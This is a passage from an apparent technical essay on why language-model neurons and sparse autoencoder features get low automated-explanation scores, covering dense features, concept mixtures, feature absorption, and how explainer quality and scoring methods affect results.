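**Position.** A position feature activates according to a word's distance from a boundary, so the words that activate it need not share any meaning. The boundary may also lie outside the excerpt. Paulo and colleagues, for example, gave their explainer 32-token excerpts regardless of where in the text the activation occurred, so it could not have detected that a feature tracks distance from the start of a long document. The role of a position feature is still easy to state. Tracking the distance into a sentence, for instance, helps a model predict when the period will come. Some of these features track paragraphs, and extra line breaks that the researchers inserted did not affect them, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks. However, the cut-off, a rank correlation of 0.4, is lenient because it accounts for only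 16% of the variance in the ranks.

**Output uncertainty.** Some dense features affect the model's confidence in its prediction more than which token it predicts. The model's last step turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token, and some directions in that state have almost no direct effect on the scores. But just before this step, the model rescales the whole state to a standard size, so a large component in one of those directions shrinks everything else, including the differences between token scores. If there are two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88%. Halving the difference lowers this to 73%.

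To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the features' directions one at a time and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain. Some removals changed the entropy much more than removing random features did. Removing one pair made the model more certain, and this effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the rescaling fixed, as we would expect if the pair works through it. Removing others had almost no effect, so their role remains unknown. The texts that activate these features show no clear pattern, and the tokens that the features promote are mostly fragments the model rarely saw in training. Someone who saw only these texts and tokens could easily take the features for alien concepts.

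Some dense features promote tokens that start with a particular letter. One at layer 25 promotes tokens such as "RI", "rb" and "getR", and 98 of its top 100 tokens start with R. It activates where a word starting with R might come next, which could be almost anywhere. To find the pattern from the activating texts, an explainer would have to predict the next word in each one, but the list of promoted tokens shows it immediately. The layer has 114 of these first-letter features, and 21 of them are dense, about a fifth of the layer's dense features.

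That implies roughly 105 dense features at layer 25, or about 0.6% of the dictionary, even though the model's last layers have more dense features than its middle layers. So in a random sample of features, density can explain only a small share of the low scores, well below the five percentage points assumed for dead and dense features in the earlier illustration.

Many dense features in early layers activate mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and much less on words like "the" and "in". This short description would do fairly well as an explanation, since its AUC is about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no prediction equals a balanced accuracy of 0.8. An explainer might still miss it, because the feature activates on so many different words that the examples look random unless one considers part of speech. The category is also imperfect, since the opposite feature in one pair activates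 on proper nouns as well as function words.

**Main axis of variation.** The first principal component is the direction along which the model's internal states vary most. One pair of dense features consistently lies close to it. The autoencoder learns this pair because reconstructing the direction greatly reduces its error, but that doesn't explain what the direction does for the language model. The researchers couldn't immediately interpret these features, which persisted when the size or sparsity of the dictionary changed. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, had linked dense features to the principal directions more generally, but in the full study few other dense features lay mainly along the top five.

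### The context-binding test

Dense features in the middle layers often stay active over long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one text to the next. In one article, a feature from layer 12 activates on facts about a casino while its opposite activates on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two features activate on healthcare and on a press conference.

Descriptions of these features vary in the same way. When Sun and colleagues gave a language model five examples from a single text, it wrote specific descriptions, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. When the five examples came from different texts, it wrote vague ones, such as lists of related items. Neither kind of description would help a scorer much on new texts.

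The researchers' hypothesis is that such a pair works like a register, a place where the model keeps track of which topic is currently active. They call this context binding and tested it by steering:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases in it that activated each feature of a pair for at least five tokens in a row.
2. The model continued the text without steering. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the continuation was more like the first feature's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
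3. The researchers repeated this while steering towards each feature. They removed both features' directions from the internal state, then added one back at twice its earlier strength in that text.
4. They counted how often the verdict changed, and what share of the changes went in the direction of the steering.

If steering had no effect on the topic, we would expect about half of the changes to go the right way. For several pairs, more than 75% did. Every pair considered had at least 40 changes, and 30 or more out of 40 would go the right way by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The evidence is weaker because these were the best pairs from a larger group, but steering does seem to move the text towards the topic the feature was tracking.

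The judge then compared the continuations with phrases that activated the same features in other texts. Across the 11 best pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. For the pair in the casino example, it rose from 4% to 71%. This fits the idea that the features have no fixed topic.

But it is weaker evidence than the change in verdicts. A continuation of an article about a casino will resemble other phrases from that article more than phrases about healthcare or music, so we would expect more unclear verdicts out of context even if the feature had one fixed, abstract meaning.

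Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might represent something general that people find hard to interpret. In both articles above, for instance, one feature seems to cover the subject and the other the news about it. Two examples are far too few to support this reading, but such a distinction could also produce the steering results, and an explainer comparing topics could easily miss it. The same is true of a general distinction that people lack.

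These features also come close to meeting the three conditions that Pierucci and colleagues set for a candidate xeno-representation. Researchers can find them in many texts, steering with them changes what the model writes, and attempts to interpret them give unstable results. Yet if the register hypothesis is right, their role is easy to understand. Even a correct description of it would score low, because "active while the passage is on one of its two main topics" doesn't specify which topic.

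### The dense features that remain

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features, even with fairly generous cut-offs. Most of their analysis covers only one model, with one dictionary size per layer. No one seems to have added to the six kinds or repeated the context-binding test in 2026.

The researchers suggest ordinary explanations for the unexplained features, though some could still represent alien concepts. A dense feature might be a noisy sum of several sparse features that would each make sense alone, or it might combine two dense quantities. For example, features that track distance from the last period often track distance from the last line break too. Because dense features are so often active together, an autoencoder can reconstruct the model's states about as well from such combinations as from the original quantities, so training does little to separate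 them.

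## How do mixtures and combinations of human concepts lower a score?

A unit can score low even when every concept it responds to is familiar. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of an image-model neuron that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This is a mixture ("A or B or C"), where any one of several unrelated things activates the unit. A combination (such as "A and B but not C") activates only when several conditions are all met, for example on text about mathematics and history that is not a biography. A short description that names only A is too narrow for the mixture and too broad for the combination.

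### Why neurons mix concepts

Superposition is the usual explanation for mixtures. Concepts share neurons because their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents cats as the activations (1, 0), cars as (0, 1) and boats as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron activates on both cats and boats, which are unrelated, but the two neurons together still distinguish all three concepts. An error occurs only when cats and cars appear together, because (1, 1) looks like a strong signal for boats. If cats and cars each appear independently on 1% of tokens, this happens on one token in 10,000. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, superposition is worthwhile only if the concepts are rare enough that they seldom appear together.

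Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the title of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. For example, two neurons could represent just two concepts as the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These directions are perpendicular, but the first neuron still responds to both concepts.

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) found that concepts don't share neurons entirely at random. Some overlaps recur across models, and interventions based on overlaps shared by two small models also changed the behavior of larger ones. If superposition is the only cause, the overlaps should be largely an accident of training, so this recurrence could mean that the models group things in a way people don't. It could also mean that similar training text leads different models to put the same concepts together, perhaps because those concepts rarely occur in the same passage.

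There is some evidence that mixing increases with depth. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) found that some neurons in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, respond most strongly to images that fall into separate clusters people can name. The paper's index of this splitting was substantially higher in later layers. A similar trend in language models would help explain why GPT-2 XL's scores fell with depth. However, the index is higher when clusters match labelled categories, so it would tend to miss a mixture with parts that nobody can name.

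### How much mixing costs

Suppose a unit is either on or off, a description names just one of its concepts, and the scorer applies that description perfectly. Let $q$ be the share of tokens on which the unit activates and $p$ the share on which the named concept occurs. The covariance between prediction and activity is $p - pq$, and the two variances are $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$, so the correlation is

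$$r = \frac{p(1-q)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

The table applies this to a unit that activates on 10% of tokens, with those tokens split equally among $k$ concepts. The last column gives the balanced accuracy in a detection test if each activating text contains one of the concepts and no other text fits the description.

| Concepts in the mixture | Correlation | Detection score |
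|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A unit that responds to several human concepts can score low because its explanation leaves some of them out. If the explanation misses a second concept that accounts for just over a third of the unit's activity, the score stays below 0.8, the level at which OpenAI counted a neuron as well explained. Jeff Wu has said that many neurons respond to five or six different things, in which case an explanation that names only one of them would score at most about 0.4.

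Mixing alone is unlikely to account for the 2023 scores, though. A unit this active would need to mix about 42 equal concepts for a perfectly applied description of one of them to score as low as 0.147, the average for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. A less extreme possibility is a mixture of five concepts, which limits the score to 0.43, combined with a simulator whose predictions correlate at only 0.34 with the described concept. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the other four concepts, the two correlations multiply to give a score of about 0.15.

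Scores also fail to reveal some mixtures. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation, with little overlap. Suppose two concepts each occur on 5% of tokens, one producing an activation of 8 and the other an activation of 2. A description of the stronger concept would score 0.97 and a description of the weaker one 0.19. An explainer that sees only the top examples will describe the stronger one, so the neuron would look well explained even though the description omits the weaker concept.

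The same formula covers combinations if we swap $p$ and $q$. Suppose the unit activates on 1% of tokens, and the description names only "mathematics", which fits 10%. The correlation on random text is again 0.30. But in a detection test where the description fits 10% of texts and the unit activates on 1%, the scorer would accept every activating text and reject about 91% of the others, for a score of 0.95. Standard tests therefore lower the score much more when a description leaves out parts of a mixture than when it leaves out conditions of a combination.

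### Searching for better directions

If mixing causes low scores, other directions in the same layer should score higher than its neurons. OpenAI tried this in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht describe the search, it started from random directions and repeated two steps:

1. Describe the direction and simulate its activations from the description, as for a neuron.
2. Hold the simulated activations fixed and adjust the direction so that its real activations correlate better with them.

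The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer evidently contains information about describable concepts that can't be seen separately in its individual neurons.

It is much less clear whether the model uses these directions. The second step changes the direction to fit the description, so the search is designed to produce high scores. Each of GPT-2 XL's layers has 6,400 neurons, so the search can adjust 6,400 weights. With that many, a direction can usually match any pattern on a few thousand tokens, so only scores on fresh text are informative. Even on fresh text, a high score shows that someone could read the concept out of the layer, but later layers might not use it. To find out, researchers would have to remove the direction and see whether the model's predictions change in the way the description implies.

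The search also provides little evidence about alien concepts. It moves towards whatever the explainer can describe, so it would not reveal an alien concept in the same layer.

### Neurons compared with features

Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because their training never uses a description. Paulo and colleagues compared their features with neurons from the same models, using the same explainer and scorer. These are the median scores:

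| What they scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000-feature autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000-feature autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The researchers made the neurons sparse by counting only the 32 most active ones at each token, which raised their scores. When they counted 256, the median fuzzing score for Gemma's neurons fell from 0.62 to 0.59. Sparsity therefore seems to explain some of the features' advantage, but the neurons still scored far lower than the features when only 32 were counted.

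This is good evidence that the neurons' low scores aren't a sign of alien concepts. Gemma has the same concepts whether researchers look at its neurons or its features, but the typical score is not far above chance for neurons and fairly good for features. The comparison leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it can't show that mixing is the only problem with neurons. If a neuron mixes five or six concepts, a perfect description of one of them would get a detection score of about 0.59, but a bad description of a neuron with a single concept could get the same score.

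The advantage also varied by layer in Cunningham and colleagues' small Pythia model. Features scored far better than other kinds of direction in the early layers but hardly better in the last one, perhaps because late features, like late neurons, relate more to the model's output.

Features can also be mixtures. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together. In one toy example, a single feature had to represent two concepts, and the second occurred only when the first did. The feature's direction pointed mostly towards the first concept and about a quarter as strongly towards the second.

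Some mergers are easy to describe. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, works out when an autoencoder does better with one feature for fruit than with separate ones for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose $k$ of the fruits occur in the same state, each active feature costs a penalty $\lambda$, and using the fruit feature alone leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ per fruit. Separate features cost $k\lambda$ and the fruit feature costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$, so the fruit feature is cheaper when

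$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. A person would readily describe the merged feature as "fruit". A merged feature is harder to describe when no single word covers all its concepts.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries, by contrast, often replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one autoencoder with separate features for words starting with "l" and words starting with "L". Such splitting needn't lower a score, because each narrower feature is as easy to describe as the broad one.

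Absorption is more troublesome. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a "maths" feature fails to activate because an "algebra" feature activates instead. Dorrell describes how training penalizes two separate features more than one feature that points along two directions at once. Training therefore favors an algebra feature that includes the maths direction, and a maths feature that does not activate on algebra. If the same happens with topology and statistics, the maths feature ends up following a simple rule with a list of odd exceptions.

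Chanin and colleagues produced this effect on purpose by training an autoencoder with four features on artificial data generated from four known features. When the known features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one known feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's feature for the broader one stopped activating whenever the narrower one was present.

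They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. A feature in layer 3 activates on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that represents S. So the model treats "short" as an S-word, and the exception comes from the autoencoder. Absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested and was more common in larger and sparser ones.

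Someone who noticed a feature for S-words with a few dozen arbitrary exceptions might reasonably suspect a hidden distinction, but the feature's score might not be very low. For a rare feature, the correlation is about $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the share of tokens fitting the description that activate the feature. The correlation is about 0.89 if a fifth of those tokens don't activate it, and about 0.71 if half don't. A test with few random texts may not contain any of the exceptions, in which case they wouldn't lower the score.

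In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) think that absorption often doesn't involve a broad concept that contains a narrower one. In 36 autoencoders for the same Gemma model, they took the narrowest feature that activates on at least 70% of the tokens starting with a given letter. That feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b", for example, also activates on "getBean" and "listBox". They read it as roughly "the letter near the start", but a rule they fitted to it reached an F1 score of only 0.55 on the full vocabulary. One feature for "s" missed 682 tokens, 306 of which activated a feature for the fragment "st", which also covers "estanding". The two features overlap, but neither contains the other.

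On this reading, some of the exceptions reflect groupings that differ slightly from the ones people use, such as "the letter near the start", which is unusual but not hard to understand.

### Descriptions built from smaller parts

If a unit represents a combination of concepts, a description that names each one should fit it better. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described image-model neurons with logical formulas instead of sentences. As *CoSy* (2024) explains, the search starts with single labelled concepts, keeps the formulas that fit best, extends them with AND, OR or NOT, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. Fit is the area that both the neuron and the formula pick out, divided by the area that at least one of them picks out.

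The fit improved as formulas grew to about ten concepts, and little after that. One neuron that had seemed to detect bullrings turned out to detect fields in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random neurons along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. These are their own judgments about one image network, so the exact split may not hold for language models. Still, the result shows that both kinds of unit can be common in the same network, and that a one-concept label can miss what either kind responds to.

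A better fit doesn't prove much by itself, because a formula with hundreds of ORs could just list the inputs that activate a neuron. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that the best possible fit would approach 1 if formulas had no length limit, and that researchers usually stop at about three concepts. So it matters how much each added concept improves the fit, and whether the formula still works on inputs that weren't used to choose it. The same caution applies to newer explainers such as *NeuronScope* (2026) and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which allow several descriptions for one unit.

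Zhang and colleagues tested how often combinations of two features follow a simple rule. They found a rule that fit well (F1 above 0.7) for 31% of "A and B" combinations, but for only 1–4% of "A but not B" combinations. Absorption leaves behind features of the "A but not B" form, which may be why their exceptions look arbitrary. In one successful case, a feature for forms of "add" and one for sorting verbs were both active on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs often activated together, but the researchers could find no meaning for them.

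Researchers can also break a feature into parts by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues mention a feature for "Einstein" that split into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Several features can also combine to make up one human concept. When Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on an image model, the best single feature for the tench, a fish, had an F1 score of 0.45. Requiring five features to be active at once raised this to 0.77. Each of the five helps to exclude things that aren't tench, but "tench" would be a poor description of any one of them. The low score of that description would not show whether the model has an ordinary concept of the fish.

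### When does a combination become a new concept?

Many supposed mixtures may be single concepts. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* explored GPT-2 XL and rarely found neurons that respond to truly unrelated things. Most seemed to have one abstract theme, such as the closing remarks of a sales email. The post compares them to *tarouf*, an Iranian concept that takes several English words to describe, and to the word "gate", which might look polysemantic to people who have separate words for car gates and pedestrian gates. According to Zhang and colleagues, Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's 2023 study, also argued in 2026 that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect one coherent pattern. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples, so whatever activates a neuron is a concept, and calling the neuron polysemantic only means that it doesn't match the human vocabulary.

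The other answer is that a set of examples isn't enough to make a concept. If it were, every unit would have a concept, including the units of a network with random weights, so the definition couldn't separate a new concept from an accident. Finding a theme after the fact is also easy. In the post's least tidy example, a neuron activates on erotic stories and cooking instructions, which the author connects through a general theme of pleasure. If the theme is pleasure, the neuron should also activate on descriptions of massages or fine wine. If it activates only on the two original topics, it is a mixture, better described as "erotica or recipes".

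How later layers use the unit's activity also matters. Under superposition, they use other neurons to distinguish cats from cars and then process the two differently. If they instead respond in much the same way to everything that activates the unit, the model is treating those things as one kind, and it seems fair to say it has a concept of that kind.

Even then, the concept may not be alien. Pierucci and colleagues don't count new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a mermaid, as alien. By that standard, "mathematics and history but not biography" isn't alien either, since people can learn it in seconds even though it has no name. It's less clear whether this applies to a rule with hundreds of conditions. A person could check each condition and still have no idea why the model groups those cases together, so people may not understand a concept as a whole even when it can be described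 entirely in human concepts.

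## How much of a low score is due to the explainer?

No short description could capture a rule with hundreds of conditions, but explainers also miss very simple patterns. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose strongest activations include a notice to shareholders, a Russian message about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. A language model wrote five descriptions of the neuron. Four, on themes such as official documentation or particular capital letters, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, about word fragments containing "ab", scored 0.86. The letters appear in "ABLE", "NOTABUG", "stabilito" and, in Cyrillic, "наборов".

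The neuron and the test were the same for all five descriptions, so the differences in score can't be facts about the neuron. More generally, write $s(u,d)$ for the score that description $d$ gets for unit $u$ on a fixed test. If an explainer comes up with description $d_e$, then

$$s(u, d_e) \le \max_d s(u, d)$$

where the right-hand side is the score of the best possible description. An explainer's score is therefore only a lower bound on how well words can describe the unit. A high score shows that a good description exists, at least for the texts tested, but a low score doesn't show that there is none. If a better explainer raises a feature's score from 0.1 to 0.6, at least 0.5 of the original shortfall was due to the description.

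This reasoning works only if the scorer and the kind of texts stay the same. Keeping the best of many descriptions also favors ones that scored well by luck, so the gain should also appear on fresh texts. When Choi and colleagues kept the best of 25 descriptions for each of 100 neurons, scores on fresh texts differed from the original ones by only 0.04 on average.

### Better models and better prompts

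In OpenAI's 2023 study, people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and Atkinson and Feucht note that the gains from larger explainers came slowly.

Low scores were partly due to the layout of the examples. OpenAI's prompt put each token on its own line with its activation beside it, which makes the text hard to follow. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) instead showed the explainer ordinary text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. On random GPT-2 XL neurons, this raised GPT-3.5's average simulation score from 0.096 to 0.125, about what GPT-4 scored with the original layout. GPT-4's score barely improved. Scores were low with both layouts, so the layout can't explain most of the 2023 results, but it did make GPT-3.5 look like a worse explainer than it was.

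By October 2024, human descriptions no longer scored higher than automated ones. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce sampled 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best ones. The new explainer then wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, and the researchers kept the best one for each. On 100 random neurons, these descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert, one of the researchers, saw the same examples and could revise a description after checking its score, but wrote only about three per neuron.

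The choice of simulator affected the scores more than whether a human or a machine wrote the descriptions. The scores of 0.61 and 0.55 come from a simulator that the researchers had trained on automatic descriptions. With an ordinary prompted model as the simulator, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.34. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator might learn connections between descriptions and activations that people wouldn't follow, in which case a high score would be poor evidence that anyone understands the neuron.

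The average score of the best of $k$ descriptions rose quickly at first as $k$ increased, then levelled off, following a power law. Paulo and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using prompts they had developed for a different model, scored little higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and that both did about as well as a human. This could mean that many units have no good short description. Choi and colleagues' results seem to support this, since the neurons that were hard for the expert tended to be hard for the machine. But the expert and the machine worked from the same short excerpts, so they could easily have missed the same things.

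### Letting the explainer run experiments

If every example that activates a feature contains "can't", the feature might respond to that word, to any negative contraction, or to people complaining. More examples of the same kind will fit all three explanations, but testing the feature on "don't" and "won't" will show which is right.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, let GPT-5 run such experiments on sparse autoencoder features and similar units:

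1. GPT-5 reads the 10 texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a new text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
3. The subject model processes the text, and GPT-5 sees how strongly the feature activates.
4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries a different text. The cycle repeats until it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or run out of turns.
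5. It combines the accepted hypotheses into one description.

For comparison, GPT-5 also described the same features in a single pass. The researchers then gave both sets of descriptions two tests. Generative accuracy starts with a language model writing new sentences from the description. It is the share of those sentences that activate the feature at more than half the highest level in the 10 original texts. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on texts that the explainer hasn't seen. These are half of the 12 combinations of model and layer that they tested:

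| Model and layer | Generative, single pass | Generative, with experiments | Predictive, single pass | Predictive, with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
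| Qwen3-4B, layer 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Across all 12 features, experiments raised average generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71. One feature in Qwen3-4B suggests why the two tests differ so much. The single-pass description was negative contractions with "n't", but the feature activates on "can't" and not at all on "won't" or "don't". In existing texts that activate the feature, the broad description still leads a simulator to the right token. But a model that writes new sentences from that description will use many different contractions, most of which won't activate the feature.

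Each row covers only ten features. If generative accuracy varies between features with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over ten features has a standard error of about 0.13. The rise from 0.12 to 0.67 is much too large to be chance, but the rise from 0.12 to 0.23 could be.

GPT-5 also refined its descriptions using feedback similar to what the generative test measures, which favors narrow descriptions. If a feature activates on "can't" and on several unrelated words, a description that mentions only "can't" can get a perfect generative score, because every sentence written from it will activate the feature. The predictive test penalizes such omissions more, and the gains were smaller there.

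### Training an explainer on activations

In June 2026, He, Zhao and colleagues published a larger comparison, *SAEExplainer*, with 300 features per layer. They trained an explainer that describes a feature without reading any example texts. They add the feature's direction to the explainer's internal state, and it writes a description from that. They first trained it to imitate the descriptions on Neuronpedia. It then wrote six descriptions for each of several thousand other features, another model wrote four texts from each description, and the researchers measured how strongly the texts activated the feature. They then trained the explainer to favor the descriptions whose texts activated the feature most strongly over plausible ones whose texts activated it less.

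The table gives generative accuracy, in percent, for features that the explainer had not seen in training:

| Model and layer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21 | 39 | 40 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 28 | 49 | 49 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34 | 54 | 56 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 28 | 47 | 50 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 38 | 35 | 44 | 54 |
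| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 27 |

In the two smaller models, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy by 18 to 22 percentage points. With 300 features, the standard error is at most about 3 points, far smaller than these gains. In Gemma 2 27B, the stronger general-purpose models helped much less, and GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini at layer 10.

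One Llama feature shows how much a score can depend on the details of a description. After the first stage of training, the explainer described the feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences written from that description activated the feature strongly enough. After the last stage, the description mentioned the building and commissioning of Royal Navy ships, including cancellations and what became of the ships, and every sentence did. The explainer had the right topic even when every sentence failed, and had only missed which part of the topic mattered.

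GPT-5 described another Llama feature as responding to verbs ending in "-s". SAEExplainer described it as responding to film titles containing "Hates", and a text written from this description activated the feature at more than four times the highest level recorded on Neuronpedia. The recorded examples evidently didn't include the texts that activate this feature most, which may be why GPT-5 described it incorrectly.

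Training on activations can make descriptions too narrow, as in the "can't" example. When He and colleagues let the explainer choose from more candidate descriptions during training, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions were a worse match for the feature's effect on the model's output. The strongest general-purpose explainers in this comparison, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also date from 2025. Stronger models are now available, so even the 27% for Gemma 2 27B is a poor guide to what an explainer could achieve.

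### What explainers are not shown

An explainer can also fail because it isn't shown the evidence it needs. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer excerpts of 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. If a feature activates on a character's name only when the character died several pages earlier, the excerpts will show the name but nothing that distinguishes it from other names.

They acknowledge that short excerpts make features with complex activation patterns harder to explain, but scores did not change significantly when they varied the excerpt length. Most features apparently don't need more context. But their test used about 500 features, and an average can hide a change in a small group of them. If 2% of the features depended on distant text and longer excerpts raised their scores by 0.2, the average would rise by only 0.004.

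Omitting a feature's effects on the output is more serious. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, but the preceding texts have no simple property in common. Its description got a detection score of 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The feature is nearly inexplicable from the input texts alone, but one word describes its effect on the output. Some dense features, such as those that promote words starting with R, are similar.

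To find such features, the researchers introduced intervention scoring. They amplify the feature while the subject model continues a prompt, and let the model continue the same prompt normally for comparison. A scorer then judges how well the description fits each continuation:

$$S(I, z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

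Here $x$ is a prompt, $G(x)$ is the distribution of ordinary continuations, and $G_I(x)$ is the distribution of continuations under the intervention $I$. The scorer assigns the description $z$ probability $p(z \mid i)$ given an altered continuation $i$, and $p(z \mid g)$ given an ordinary continuation $g$. If the log probability of $z$ is −20 given the ordinary text and −14 given the altered text, that pair of continuations contributes 6 to the average.

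A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat the same few words, which would be easy to describe whatever the feature did. The researchers therefore compared interventions of equal strength, measured by the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention. At equal strength, features scored higher than random directions. Many features that scored poorly on input-based tests had effects that were easy to describe.

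Paulo and colleagues point out that this gap could widen as subject models improve. To predict from the input when the "reputation" feature will activate, an explainer has to work out what the subject model is likely to write next. That may be hard if the subject model is very capable and the task is difficult, even when the next words are ordinary. Input-based scores could then fall as models improve, even if their concepts stay equally familiar.

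### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the right description of a real neuron, so it is hard to say how often explainers miss it. Researchers can avoid this problem by building artificial units whose meaning they choose in advance.

OpenAI made 19 neuron puzzles, which are handwritten patterns of activation with known correct explanations. Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe the patterns, then measured how similar the descriptions were to the correct explanations, using a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. The average similarities were between 0.84 and 0.87. These are only slightly higher than the similarities of 0.82 to 0.85 between GPT-3.5's descriptions of random GPT-2 XL neurons and OpenAI's published descriptions, most of which scored poorly. The puzzles are useful for comparing prompts, but we can't tell from these similarities how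 many of them the explainers solved.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) give a clearer answer in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*. They built 54 artificial units, each of which returns a higher number the closer a text is in meaning to a chosen phrase, such as "sports" or "environmentalism". They gave GPT-3 the three-word sequences that activated a unit most, and it proposed five descriptions and wrote new text for each. They then kept the description whose text activated the unit most.

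| Condition | Correct descriptions | Correct without the selection step |
|---|---|---|
| relevant texts, no noise | 88% | 75% |
| texts from a randomly chosen other topic | 67% | 54% |
| relevant texts, heavy noise | 68% | 46% |

The method missed 12% of the concepts under good conditions and about a third under worse ones, even though every concept was familiar and could be stated in a word or two. It described a unit for ungrammatical text as "language" and one for subjective text as "art and expression". Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even these results overstate how well the method works, because the example texts came from the same collection as the concepts.

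The higher these failure rates are, the less a failed description suggests that a unit is alien. Suppose 1% of units are alien and explainers always fail on them. If explainers also fail on 12% of ordinary units, a unit they fail to describe has about an 8% chance of being alien. If they fail on 33%, the chance is about 3%. GPT-3 is a weak explainer by current standards, but mixtures and combinations are much harder to describe than these artificial units.

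Explainers also seem to do better on such tests when they can run experiments. MAIA, an agent that edits and generates images to see how a neuron in an image model responds, described artificial neurons with known meanings. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people who had the same tools.

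### How do human brains score?

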